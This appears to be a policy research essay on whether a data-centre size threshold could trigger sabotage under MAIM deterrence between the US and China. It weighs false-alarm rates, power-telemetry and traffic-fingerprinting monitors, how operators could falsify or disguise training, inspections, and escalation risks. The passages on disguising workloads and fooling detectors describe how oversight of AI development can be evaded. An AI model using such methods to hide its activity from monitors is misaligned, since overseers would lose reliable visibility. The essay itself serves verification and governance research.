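A government can use size as a first filter and then apply a second test to the campuses above the threshold. The second test should look for something that dangerous projects usually have and ordinary businesses usually lack. It also has to be practical for a foreign government, but the most accurate tests need equipment or people inside the rival's buildings.

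### What a second signal would add

In the earlier example of 1,000 campuses, the low line flagged 19 dangerous sites and 490 ordinary ones, so an alarm had about a 4 per cent chance of being true. Suppose a second test catches 80 per cent of dangerous sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If its results are independent of size, about 15 of the 19 dangerous sites and 25 of the 490 ordinary ones stay on the list:

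15.2 ÷ (15.2 + 24.5) ≈ 38%

The second test makes an alarm about ten times as likely to be correct, but it also makes the government miss about five of the 20 dangerous sites rather than one.

Independence means that the second test is no more likely to flag large ordinary sites than small ones. Independence is doubtful for many possible tests, because large ordinary campuses are more likely to train models and to have fast networks. If the test wrongly flags 49 of the 980 ordinary sites and all 49 are large, the probability that a large, flagged site is dangerous is only 24 per cent.

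| Evidence after the size alarm | Dangerous sites still flagged | Ordinary sites still flagged | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 490 | 4% |
| One test, false alarms all at large sites | 15 | 49 | 24% |
| One independent test | 15 | 25 | 38% |
| Two independent tests | 12 | 1 | 91% |

Signals can also overlap. Two intelligence reports that rest on the same informant are one signal. Several tests can also miss the same project, because a state that wants to hide it will try to defeat every test it knows about.

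### Evidence a rival can gather without permission

Customer contracts are fairly easy to find in the United States, where listed companies usually disclose their largest deals. These contracts show that a campus earns money, but not what its tenants do with the chips. Contracts are harder to find in China, where DeepSeek has not even confirmed that it is planning a gigawatt of capacity.

Customer traffic is more direct evidence. A campus that serves customers sends out a steady stream of replies, whereas a training run or a recursion could keep most of its results on site. The operator and its network suppliers can measure this traffic. A foreign intelligence agency might intercept some of it, although encryption would normally hide the content. Heavy traffic shows that a site has customers, but some of its chips could still be doing other work.

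Secrecy is common in ordinary business, though it may look suspicious. Epoch AI names a user for only 74 per cent of the sites in its database. If an unknown user counted as a warning sign, the test would flag about 26 per cent of ordinary sites. Even if every dangerous project hid its user, a flag would raise the probability that a site is dangerous only from 4 to 13 per cent.

A military tenant would be stronger evidence of a government's intentions, and procurement records, unusual security or spies might reveal one. But armed forces also buy computing for logistics and office work, and a private company could start a recursion without military involvement.

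Fast links between buildings are weak evidence of danger because companies also use them to train large models for sale. The cables are buried, so a rival would need informants or suppliers' records to find them.

People who work at a site can reveal what no outside measurement shows. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) compares 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. He suggests as a model an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010. However, a small, loyal team may never produce an informant.

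### Telling training from serving

Several research teams have tried to distinguish training from serving by their physical effects. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Power use during serving is usually less regular because customers' requests start and finish at different times.

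Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use, to detect AI training. They recorded about 1,400 runs of training, serving and non-AI work on nine types of chip. Their classifier identified 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest kinds of disguised training, which were not in its training data.

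An operator could falsify these readings because it controls the software that reports them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped their own current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the chip updates the model. For the hardest disguise they tried, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, but an extra rule raised it to at least 98 per cent. They tested only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to every chip being monitored.

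Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. An inspector first records a chip doing the work its operator has declared, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different. On one H200 chip, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held, an inspector watching 1,000 chips would get about 114 false alarms an hour.

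The method also depends on a good reference recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so the inspector will notice the problem. A corrupted recording is worse because the monitor can miss training without raising any alarm.

A single power meter for the whole site would be more practical than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter, taking at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute periods. At that rate, a site with no large training run would cause nearly three false alarms a day. When they combined the readings over a day, three of 2,000 sites without a large training run caused a false alarm, and the test detected 87 per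 cent of runs under the most effective disguise they tried.

These results come entirely from simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their model of serving against measurements from a real site. They also warn that the meter detects a regular rhythm, which does not always come from training. Servers that only process incoming prompts, or that work through large batches of requests, may produce a similar one.

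None of these methods works from orbit. Even the site meter has to be connected to the power supply. Published electricity totals, such as those for Ulanqab, average over too long a period to show a rhythm that lasts about a second.

### Why AI-run research can look like serving

Even a perfect training detector would not be enough for a government to identify a recursion, because ordinary companies train models too and much of a recursion's computing would resemble serving. Suppose a government applied a detector with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates to the 19 dangerous and 490 ordinary sites. If all of the dangerous sites and 30 per cent of the ordinary ones were training models, the probability that a flagged site was dangerous would be about 11 per cent, up from 4 per cent before the test. If half of the dangerous sites were instead doing AI-run research that looked like serving, the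 probability would rise to only about 6 per cent.

Scher likewise concludes that classifying chips' activity as training or serving could help enforce a ban on training, but not most realistic restrictions on research. Those restrictions depend on the content of the work, so an inspector would need to examine the models' inputs and outputs.

Software could do this automatically. AI companies already scan for prohibited uses of their models, and Scher expects that they could add AI research to the list without much trouble. He thinks it would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the scanning covered everything. The software would also have to distinguish a customer building a small model from a company automating its own research, and users might disguise their requests.

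The research may not need a large site either. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work on fewer than eight H100e. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project aiming for a decisive lead would probably need more computing power eventually.

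### Declarations, location checks and inspectors

A government can learn more if operators cooperate. Most simply, a company can declare who uses a site and for what. Companies' announcements are not always accurate, as FAS found at the Ajman data centre, but a declaration at least gives inspectors specific claims to check.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check declarations against a site's traffic. Devices on every data line into and out of the site would compute a short digital fingerprint of the traffic. Inspectors would keep the fingerprints while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later choose records at random for a secure facility to examine, and any altered record would not match its fingerprint. The team calculates that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of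 exposing an operator that misreported 0.1 per cent of its records.

This device is still only a design. It would also need physical monitoring of the site to make sure no data leaves by another route. The device would make the results of hidden work hard to send out, but it would not directly prevent the work. A recursion might have little to send out until it had succeeded.

Operators could also accept limits on their networks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The groups could still serve text but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The limits would hamper services that move a lot of data, such as video. They would also do little about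 a recursion, since 128 H100s have 16 times the capacity in the estimate Scher cites. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists further open questions, including how to confirm such limits remotely and how to let operators replace broken chips.

Chip location checks could help find smuggled chips and undeclared sites, which size estimates from satellite images may miss, but they would not show what the chips were doing. In such a check, a chip exchanges messages with servers in several known places, and the response times show roughly where it is. According to Scher and Thiergart, the checks would need new chips or an added processor, and probably better protection against tampering. An American scheme would not cover Huawei's chips unless China agreed to take part.

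Inspectors could start sooner. They could count chips, install cameras and, with enough access, read the code. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often make up for immature technology. Scher points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

An AI system could review an AI company's code and experiment records and report only possible violations, so foreign officials would not have to read everything else. But both governments would have to trust the reviewing system, which might be incompetent or open to manipulation. Inspectors also can't visit sites they don't know about, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

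Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more optimistic about combining methods. They propose six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months:

- security features built into chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
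- national intelligence

If the layers were independent, a few of them could turn a 4 per cent alarm into strong evidence. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could currently get round the first three, which need substantial further research. The other three need less preparation, but it is unclear how effective they would be, because people can lie or stay silent.

### What a company would lose

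A company that opened its campus to inspectors would risk its most valuable secrets. A trained model is a set of numbers that a thief can copy, and the code that produced it may be just as valuable to a competitor. Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures this information could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. A resident inspector poses much less risk to a nuclear power plant, since the plant itself can't be copied.

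A company that rents out computers may also have promised its customers confidentiality, and some of them might leave if inspectors could examine their data. Interruptions would be expensive for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue in the second quarter of 2026 works out at about $127 million a day. Baker and colleagues add that verification without proper limits could slow innovation and concentrate information and power.

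Under MAIM, the inspectors might work for the government threatening to attack. A visit that showed them how a campus gets its power and cooling could help that government plan sabotage.

Some of these losses are avoidable. Inspectors could hold fingerprints of the data instead of the data itself, or receive only a yes or no from a facility that both sides trusted. The company would still bear most of the burden, while much of the benefit, a lower risk of conflict, would go to everyone else. Few companies are likely to take part unless their government compels or compensates them, or their competitors have to accept the same terms.

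### The circularity objection

Most of the accurate tests therefore need the rival's consent. This strengthens MIRI's objection that MAIM is circular, since the threat of sabotage is meant to make the rival accept inspections, but a state needs those inspections to direct the threat at the right targets.

One solution MIRI sees is for a state to threaten assets that are not clearly connected with dangerous AI until its rival lets inspectors in. MIRI says that this appears to be unprecedented, that states have reason to resist such blackmail, and that any transparency gained by coercion would need the closest scrutiny. A cluster-size trigger comes close to this approach, because most of the campuses threatened under it could be ordinary businesses.

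Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and later develop into international verification. In its minimal form, MAIM relies on espionage and sabotage and needs no treaty. They doubt that governments will hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, but think deterrence could give them one. They also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, which would make espionage easier.

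Spying is a good answer to the logical objection because it does not need the rival's consent. Whether it works in practice depends on how accurate the spies are. To raise the chance that an alarm is correct from 4 per cent to 50 per cent, an independent source would have to be about 26 times as likely to flag a dangerous site as an ordinary one. Spies who caught 80 per cent of dangerous sites could meet that standard only if they wrongly flagged no more than about 3 per cent of ordinary ones. Better security would make this accuracy harder to achieve, even if a company adopted it only to stop thieves. If a site crossed the threshold, a demand for inspection could rest on weaker evidence than an attack would need.

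Refusing an inspection would not prove that a site is dangerous either. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival protects its project against attack and keeps rejecting transparency under mounting pressure, other states will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. But companies have ordinary reasons to keep inspectors out. If 90 per cent of dangerous sites and 60 per cent of ordinary ones refused, a refusal would raise the probability of danger only from 4 to about 5.5 per cent. Refusal would be stronger evidence if inspections were safe and cheap enough for most ordinary companies to accept.

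The two governments could also negotiate inspections without a prior threat. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could allow more cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other was keeping its commitments. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

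## Judging whether the threat would be believed

A threat can push a rival into accepting inspectors, or into giving up a project, only if the rival believes it. A simple argument suggests that a cluster-size trigger would fail this test:

1. Many commercial campuses cross the line.
2. The threatening state will not attack them all.
3. The rival knows this.
4. The rival therefore discounts the threat.

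The number of campuses over the threshold depends on which country makes the threat. At one million H100e, China would already have two American campuses to deal with. The United States would have no known Chinese ones, so an American threat would be untested rather than discredited. The argument is therefore much stronger against a Chinese threat than against an American one.

### When a state's own companies cross first

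An American threat has a different weakness, which is that American companies crossed these lines first. If Washington told Beijing that a campus of a million H100e was too dangerous to tolerate, Beijing could ask why Washington tolerates one in Tennessee and another in Texas. MIRI describes MAIM as a system in which each state limits AI development at home and threatens its rival to make it do the same, but Washington would be making the threat without imposing the limits.

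A country may carry out a threat that rests on a double standard. The United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites despite having a large nuclear arsenal of its own. But Iran had promised by treaty not to build a bomb, and China has made no such promise about data centres. A rule that size justifies an attack would also expose the United States more than China, which has far fewer large campuses, so Beijing could reasonably doubt that Washington wanted to establish one.

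China could set the threshold for its threat at one million H100e or one gigawatt without condemning its own companies by the same standard. It would lose this advantage at one gigawatt if DeepSeek or Envision completed a campus of that size.

Neither government is likely to solve the problem by restraining its own companies. MIRI suggests that states may let private firms keep working towards superintelligence because they fear that interfering would ruin their chance of winning.

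### What it would cost to attack an ordinary campus

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Once a conflict has begun, the law of armed conflict also limits what each side may attack. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains how these limits apply to data centres. A data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. The owner's contract with an army does not make a site a lawful target if the army does not use that particular site. Future military use counts only if it is almost certain. An attacker in doubt must presume that the site is civilian and may not attack it to resolve the doubt.

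This test does not depend on size. A government that knew only that a campus had a million H100e would have to presume that it was civilian. The law is disputed if armed forces share the campus with ordinary customers. The United States and Israel treat the whole of a shared building as a military target, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must also weigh the harm to the civilian servers inside.

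Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. This is a reasonable case for attacking a known recursion, but it does much less to justify attacking a campus known only to be large.

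The economic damage would also reach people with no part in the dispute. Colossus 2 runs services for Anthropic's customers, and one of Apple's data centres is in Ulanqab.

The military risks are probably the strongest reason for restraint. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they add that either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was evidently improving itself at great speed, which a data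 centre's size cannot show.

The rival may also doubt that an attack would work. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Sabotage of AI chips could be similarly limited, because operators might notice it and switch off the power before it spread far. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. MIRI acknowledges that these games are a limited sample.

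A state could frighten investors without attacking every campus. If seven campuses exceeded the size threshold and a company expected the rival to destroy one of them at random, a campus that cost $32 billion, as Abilene is expected to, would carry an expected loss of about $4.6 billion. But this would give the company no reason to avoid a recursion, since it would face the same risk if it only served customers. To deter the dangerous activity, the state would have to choose its targets by what they do, so size would no longer be the real trigger.

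### Attacks on data centres in the 2026 Iran war

A state has already attacked commercial data centres during a war. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran's response included drone and missile attacks on neighbouring countries. On 1 March its drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud division. Fortune (2026) reported Amazon's confirmation that two sites in the United Arab Emirates had been "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research and certification company, which called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers.

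Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026) report in *In the Line of Fire* that banks, payment platforms and consumer apps failed across the Gulf as a result. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities. On 5 March American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. Iranian news agencies then listed dozens of other sites in the region that they considered suitable targets.

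The evidence for Iran's justification is thin. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the Amazon sites had any military use. Just Security adds that the United States normally requires its contractors to keep military data on American soil or US bases. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) warns that such strikes could be indiscriminate and unlawful.

The damage lasted much longer than the strikes. In September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, which are separate groups of data centres. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). SMEX, a digital-rights group, reports that further Iranian attacks in March and April added to the damage there.

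These attacks make it easier to believe that a state can disable a data centre for months, at least in a region within reach of its drones. They are weaker evidence that a state would do so because of a size threshold. Iran was already at war, the host countries had no nuclear weapons, and nothing suggests that Iran chose the sites for their computing capacity. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the strikes as an attempt to restore deterrence by harming Iran's enemies and their Gulf allies. To enforce such a threshold, China or the United States would have to start a conflict with a nuclear-armed rival over a building that might be harmless.

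### The bombing of Al-Shifa

A government has also attacked a business outside a declared war, on evidence still in dispute. On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. President Clinton claimed the plant was associated with Osama bin Laden's network and producing an essential ingredient of nerve gas.

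The main physical evidence was soil from near the plant. The 9/11 Commission reports that the CIA had found in it EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Mary McCarthy, a senior White House intelligence official, initially warned that the government needed "much better intelligence" before it seriously considered any options. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, thought about what would happen if the government spared the plant and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. That seemed far worse to him than attacking a harmless plant.

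After the strike, Sudan let journalists visit the ruins of what seemed to be a harmless factory. According to the 9/11 Commission, no independent evidence has emerged to support the CIA's assessment, although Clinton, Berger and other officials continued to defend it. Human Rights Watch criticised the United States for keeping its evidence secret, rejecting a UN investigation and refusing to let an independent laboratory test the soil. Someone might also have stored or transported the chemical near the plant rather than produced it there.

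The missiles killed one person and injured eleven. The plant's owners said it had made over half of the medicines used in Sudan. They sued for at least $50 million, but American courts dismissed their claims without deciding whether the allegations against the plant were true. The D.C. Circuit's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010) held that judges could not review whether such a strike was wise. According to the ruling, American officials did not know who owned the plant when they attacked it.

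The strike may have made later threats harder to carry out. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the nature of the evidence, the failure to kill bin Laden and partisan criticism at home probably affected later decisions about using force against him, although Berger denied feeling constrained.

Al-Shifa shows that leaders who fear a catastrophe may attack a business on weak evidence, so a rival could not safely assume that a size threshold was a bluff. But Sudan had little ability to retaliate. EMPTA also has few known civilian uses, which made it much better evidence of a weapon than size is of a recursion.

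### What a rival learns from an unanswered crossing

Researchers disagree about whether a state that backs down loses credibility in later disputes. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests rather than its past behaviour. One of his cases covers the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeatedly set the Western powers deadlines and let them pass, yet American and British officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. Jonathan Mercer had earlier argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that adversaries tend to attribute a retreat to circumstances rather than weak resolve.

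Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a statistical study of international disputes, found instead that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Studies of famous crises can miss this effect, because rivals may never challenge a state with a reputation for standing firm.

Syria is the usual example, and it partly supports both sides. In August 2012 President Obama described the movement or use of chemical weapons there as a red line. A year later a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Obama prepared air strikes and asked Congress to approve them, but called them off when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Critics argue that calling off the strikes led other governments to doubt American threats. Syrian forces used sarin again in April 2017, at Khan Shaykhun, killing at least 89 people.

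However, the threat of force helped persuade Syria to hand over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. The United States, under a new president, answered the 2017 chemical attack with missiles within days, so its decision not to strike in 2013 did not mean that it never would.

Crossings of a size threshold would be more frequent and less shocking. The effect of repeated silence can be estimated with a simple model. Suppose that China announces a threshold and Washington at first considers it equally likely that Beijing is serious or bluffing. A serious Beijing would respond visibly to each crossing with probability r, while a bluffing one would never respond. After n unanswered crossings, the probability that Beijing is serious is

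P(serious) = (1 − r)^n / ((1 − r)^n + 1)

The table uses three of the American counts: the two campuses above a million H100e today, the seven projected for January 2028, and the 21 projected to exceed 300,000 H100e on that date. The values of r are illustrative.

| Chance that a serious state responds to each crossing (r) | After 2 unanswered crossings | After 7 | After 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1% | almost 0% |
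| 20% | 39% | 17% | 1% |
| 2% | 49% | 46% | 40% |

A state loses the most credibility by staying silent if it was expected to enforce the size threshold strictly. If 2 per cent of campuses are dangerous, the bottom row could describe a state that acts only against those. Such a state keeps most of its credibility, but the threshold it actually enforces is based on danger rather than size.

Press's theory does not make the size threshold credible either. A rival that looked only at present interests could still conclude, after Beijing failed to respond to seven crossings, that Beijing did not consider a campus of that size worth fighting over. The rival might not conclude that Beijing was weak in general, or that it would ignore a recursion.

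Some responses might not be recognised as responses, because the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are covert. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. That may be true of AI projects in general, but a company that blames a breakdown on faulty cooling equipment does not learn where a threshold lies.

### Whether an ambiguous line can deter

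Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible warning, reliable attribution of attacks, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three uncertain. Gradual improvement in AI is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch.

A numerical threshold appears to solve this problem, since a campus is either above a gigawatt or below it, but it would not resolve Wildeford and Delaney's second objection. People currently regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, governments would have to start treating leading training runs or the construction of large data centres as acts of war. A rival might also mistake a sincere threat for a bluff, or try to deter the attack. The United States could promise massive retaliation, harden its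 data centres and hide its progress, though Wildeford and Delaney call this a risky strategy.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also influence how people behave, even when they use deliberately loose words such as "reasonable".

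They accept that a line can be too vague. If a state threatened to sabotage any project that reached "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), its rival would not know what to avoid. They propose starting with a partly ambiguous line and clarifying it through continuing talks about how each state would respond to particular developments. If the talks failed, limited sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

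The power-grid example is less reassuring for commercial data centres. A government that blacks out another country knows that it is committing a hostile act, even if it cannot predict the punishment. A company that builds a large campus may have no hostile purpose, so ambiguity would leave it guessing whether its ordinary business was forbidden. It is also hard to prove that the nuclear threat has protected the grid, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone.

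The legal comparison is an argument against a numerical trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja describe tax law, which largely avoids loose standards, as particularly fragile. A one-gigawatt threshold could be fragile in the same way, because a developer could keep one campus at 950 MW and put the remaining computers on another.

Their reply therefore defends MAIM by largely abandoning the idea that a fixed number should trigger an attack. It still leaves room for a size threshold above which one government would ask the other to explain a campus. Washington and Beijing could agree on such a threshold in the dialogue they announced in September 2026. Each would have little reason to doubt that the other would ask, because asking carries almost no risk. Beijing could ask about Colossus 2 at any time, but a threat to destroy it would work only if Washington believed that Beijing would risk nuclear war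 over a site that rents chips to Anthropic.

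## Judging whether the threat makes conflict more or less likely

A credible threat can still make conflict more likely. Most alarms from a size threshold would probably be false, so the threshold's effect on stability depends largely on how the two governments respond to false alarms.

### How a false alarm could grow

Suppose that China has announced a threshold, and that an American company doubles a campus in Texas because its customers want more capacity. A crisis could develop in five steps:

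1. Satellite images show Beijing that the campus has crossed the threshold, and analysts report a possible bid for dominance.
2. Chinese agencies prepare to sabotage the campus, for example by breaking into the software that runs its cooling. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such preparations part of a cyber command's normal work, even when little is at stake.
3. American agencies find the intruders but cannot tell whether they are preparing an attack or have begun one.
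4. The company hardens the campus, which means making it more difficult to damage. It adds guards, disconnects the cooling controls from the internet, moves some work to other sites and stops publishing details.
5. Beijing now sees a large project that has become secretive and well defended, much as its analysts would expect a dangerous one to look.

The mistake in the last step is forgetting that the threat caused the hardening. In the earlier example of 1,000 campuses, a campus above the low line had about a 4 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose 90 per cent of dangerous campuses harden. If Beijing assumes that only 10 per cent of ordinary campuses would, it will raise its estimate to 26 per cent when it sees a campus harden. But if the threat has led 60 per cent of ordinary campuses to harden, the correct figure is 5.5 per cent. Companies have also had a separate reason to protect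 their sites since Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026.

Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers describes how such a sequence could end in a first strike. Each government fears that the other will suspect it of nearing superintelligence and attack, which gives it a reason to attack first. Each also knows that the other may reason this way. Even a government whose campuses are harmless could therefore feel pressure to strike, because the danger comes from what its rival believes.

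Strategists disagree about the fourth step. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, but Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI sites so that nobody can gain by attacking them first. He argues that the Cold War balance depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM keeps states permanently ready to do so. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient.

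A government that followed Mazarr's advice could produce signs that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as hostile. Hardening is probably less alarming if a government does it everywhere, under a public policy, before any dispute begins. Hardening a single campus a month after a warning is much easier to misread.

### Alarms that nobody answers

The opposite danger is that a government sees so many false alarms that it stops paying attention. In the earlier example, 490 of the 509 alarms were false. If analysts investigated 20 of them at random, they would have a 46 per cent chance of finding nothing dangerous, and their managers might reasonably give them other work. If three alarms in ten then got no serious attention, the government would miss about seven of the 20 dangerous projects instead of one.

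Something like this happened to Israel in 1973. In the spring it raised its readiness for an Egyptian attack that did not come. In October its intelligence analysts took similar preparations for an exercise until the last hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times. Those alarms were terrifying but short, because no missiles arrived. An alarm about an AI campus could last indefinitely, because analysts could never rule out that a site serving customers this year would house a recursion next year.

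### RAND's critique and the reply

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a US research organisation, criticised MAIM in 2025 partly because it could cause false alarms. As Mazarr recounts, they doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, in part because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with almost paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

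Critics also questioned why a rival would give in to the threat. A state that stopped its own AI programme would be about as badly off as if it had lost the programme to sabotage, so a determined state might as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, but they blame the AI race rather than MAIM. In such a race, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They argue that MAIM reduces these dangers by replacing improvised attacks with an escalation ladder, talks about red lines and, eventually, verification. Even a rival that ignored the threats would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

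This is a fairly good defence of threats against a recursion, which rivals would fear anyway, but a much weaker defence of a size threshold. Without a threshold, a campus that rents out chips might attract little hostility. A government that announces a threshold gives itself a reason to act against that campus and puts its reputation at risk if it doesn't. The defence also depends on MAIM's cooperative parts. A government that announced a threshold and prepared sabotage, but neglected talks and verification, would create the danger that RAND's researchers describe and omit the proposed remedy.

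Mazarr also doubts that there will be a decisive moment to pre-empt. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. In his judgement, neither Washington nor Beijing seemed in early 2026 to fear a sudden strategic defeat, although this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. An announced size threshold could artificially create a decisive moment, because officials would have to decide how to respond as soon as a campus crossed it.

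### Preventive war and the case of Iraq

A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas it launches a pre-emptive attack to stop one that seems imminent. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that preventive war depends on what states can see. In their theory, a state's military investments take time to change the balance of power, which gives a rival time to attack. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of war deters the state from arming, and peace prevails. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

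The theory implies that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. This is because an effective threat discourages real weapons programmes, but the states that obey it may still look suspicious.

In *What Caused the Iraq War* (2013), Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the American invasion of Iraq. They argue that a rational government could attack because it could not rule out a secret programme, and they reject the common view that misperception or other irrational behaviour caused the war.

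Some of the evidence against Iraq was ambiguous, as a large AI campus would be. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were for ordinary artillery rockets. Later investigations supported the specialists. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no active nuclear programme by the time the United States invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its programme in 1991.

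The political scientist David Lake, who had put more weight on errors of judgement, replied on The Duck of Minerva, an international-relations blog. He called the theory an important addition and summarised its claim that preventive war is more likely when war would do little harm, there is great uncertainty about the target's programme, and an attack would be effective. If bad judgement caused the Iraq war, better analysts could prevent a size threshold from leading to a similar mistake over a data centre. But if Debs and Monteiro are right, rational leaders with competent analysts could still attack a harmless one.

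Two of the three conditions make open war over a campus less likely than the invasion of Iraq was. A war between the United States and China would be enormously expensive, and sabotage might only delay a project. The third condition, uncertainty, could be just as great as it was with Iraq. A rival can easily see a campus but not what its chips are doing, so the campus lacks the transparency that keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's theory. Covert sabotage also looks much less expensive than war, so the theory gives more reason to expect covert attacks on harmless campuses than missile strikes. Iraq's experience also suggests that inspections will not prevent an attack if the threatening state doubts the results.

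### What recent models and exercises add

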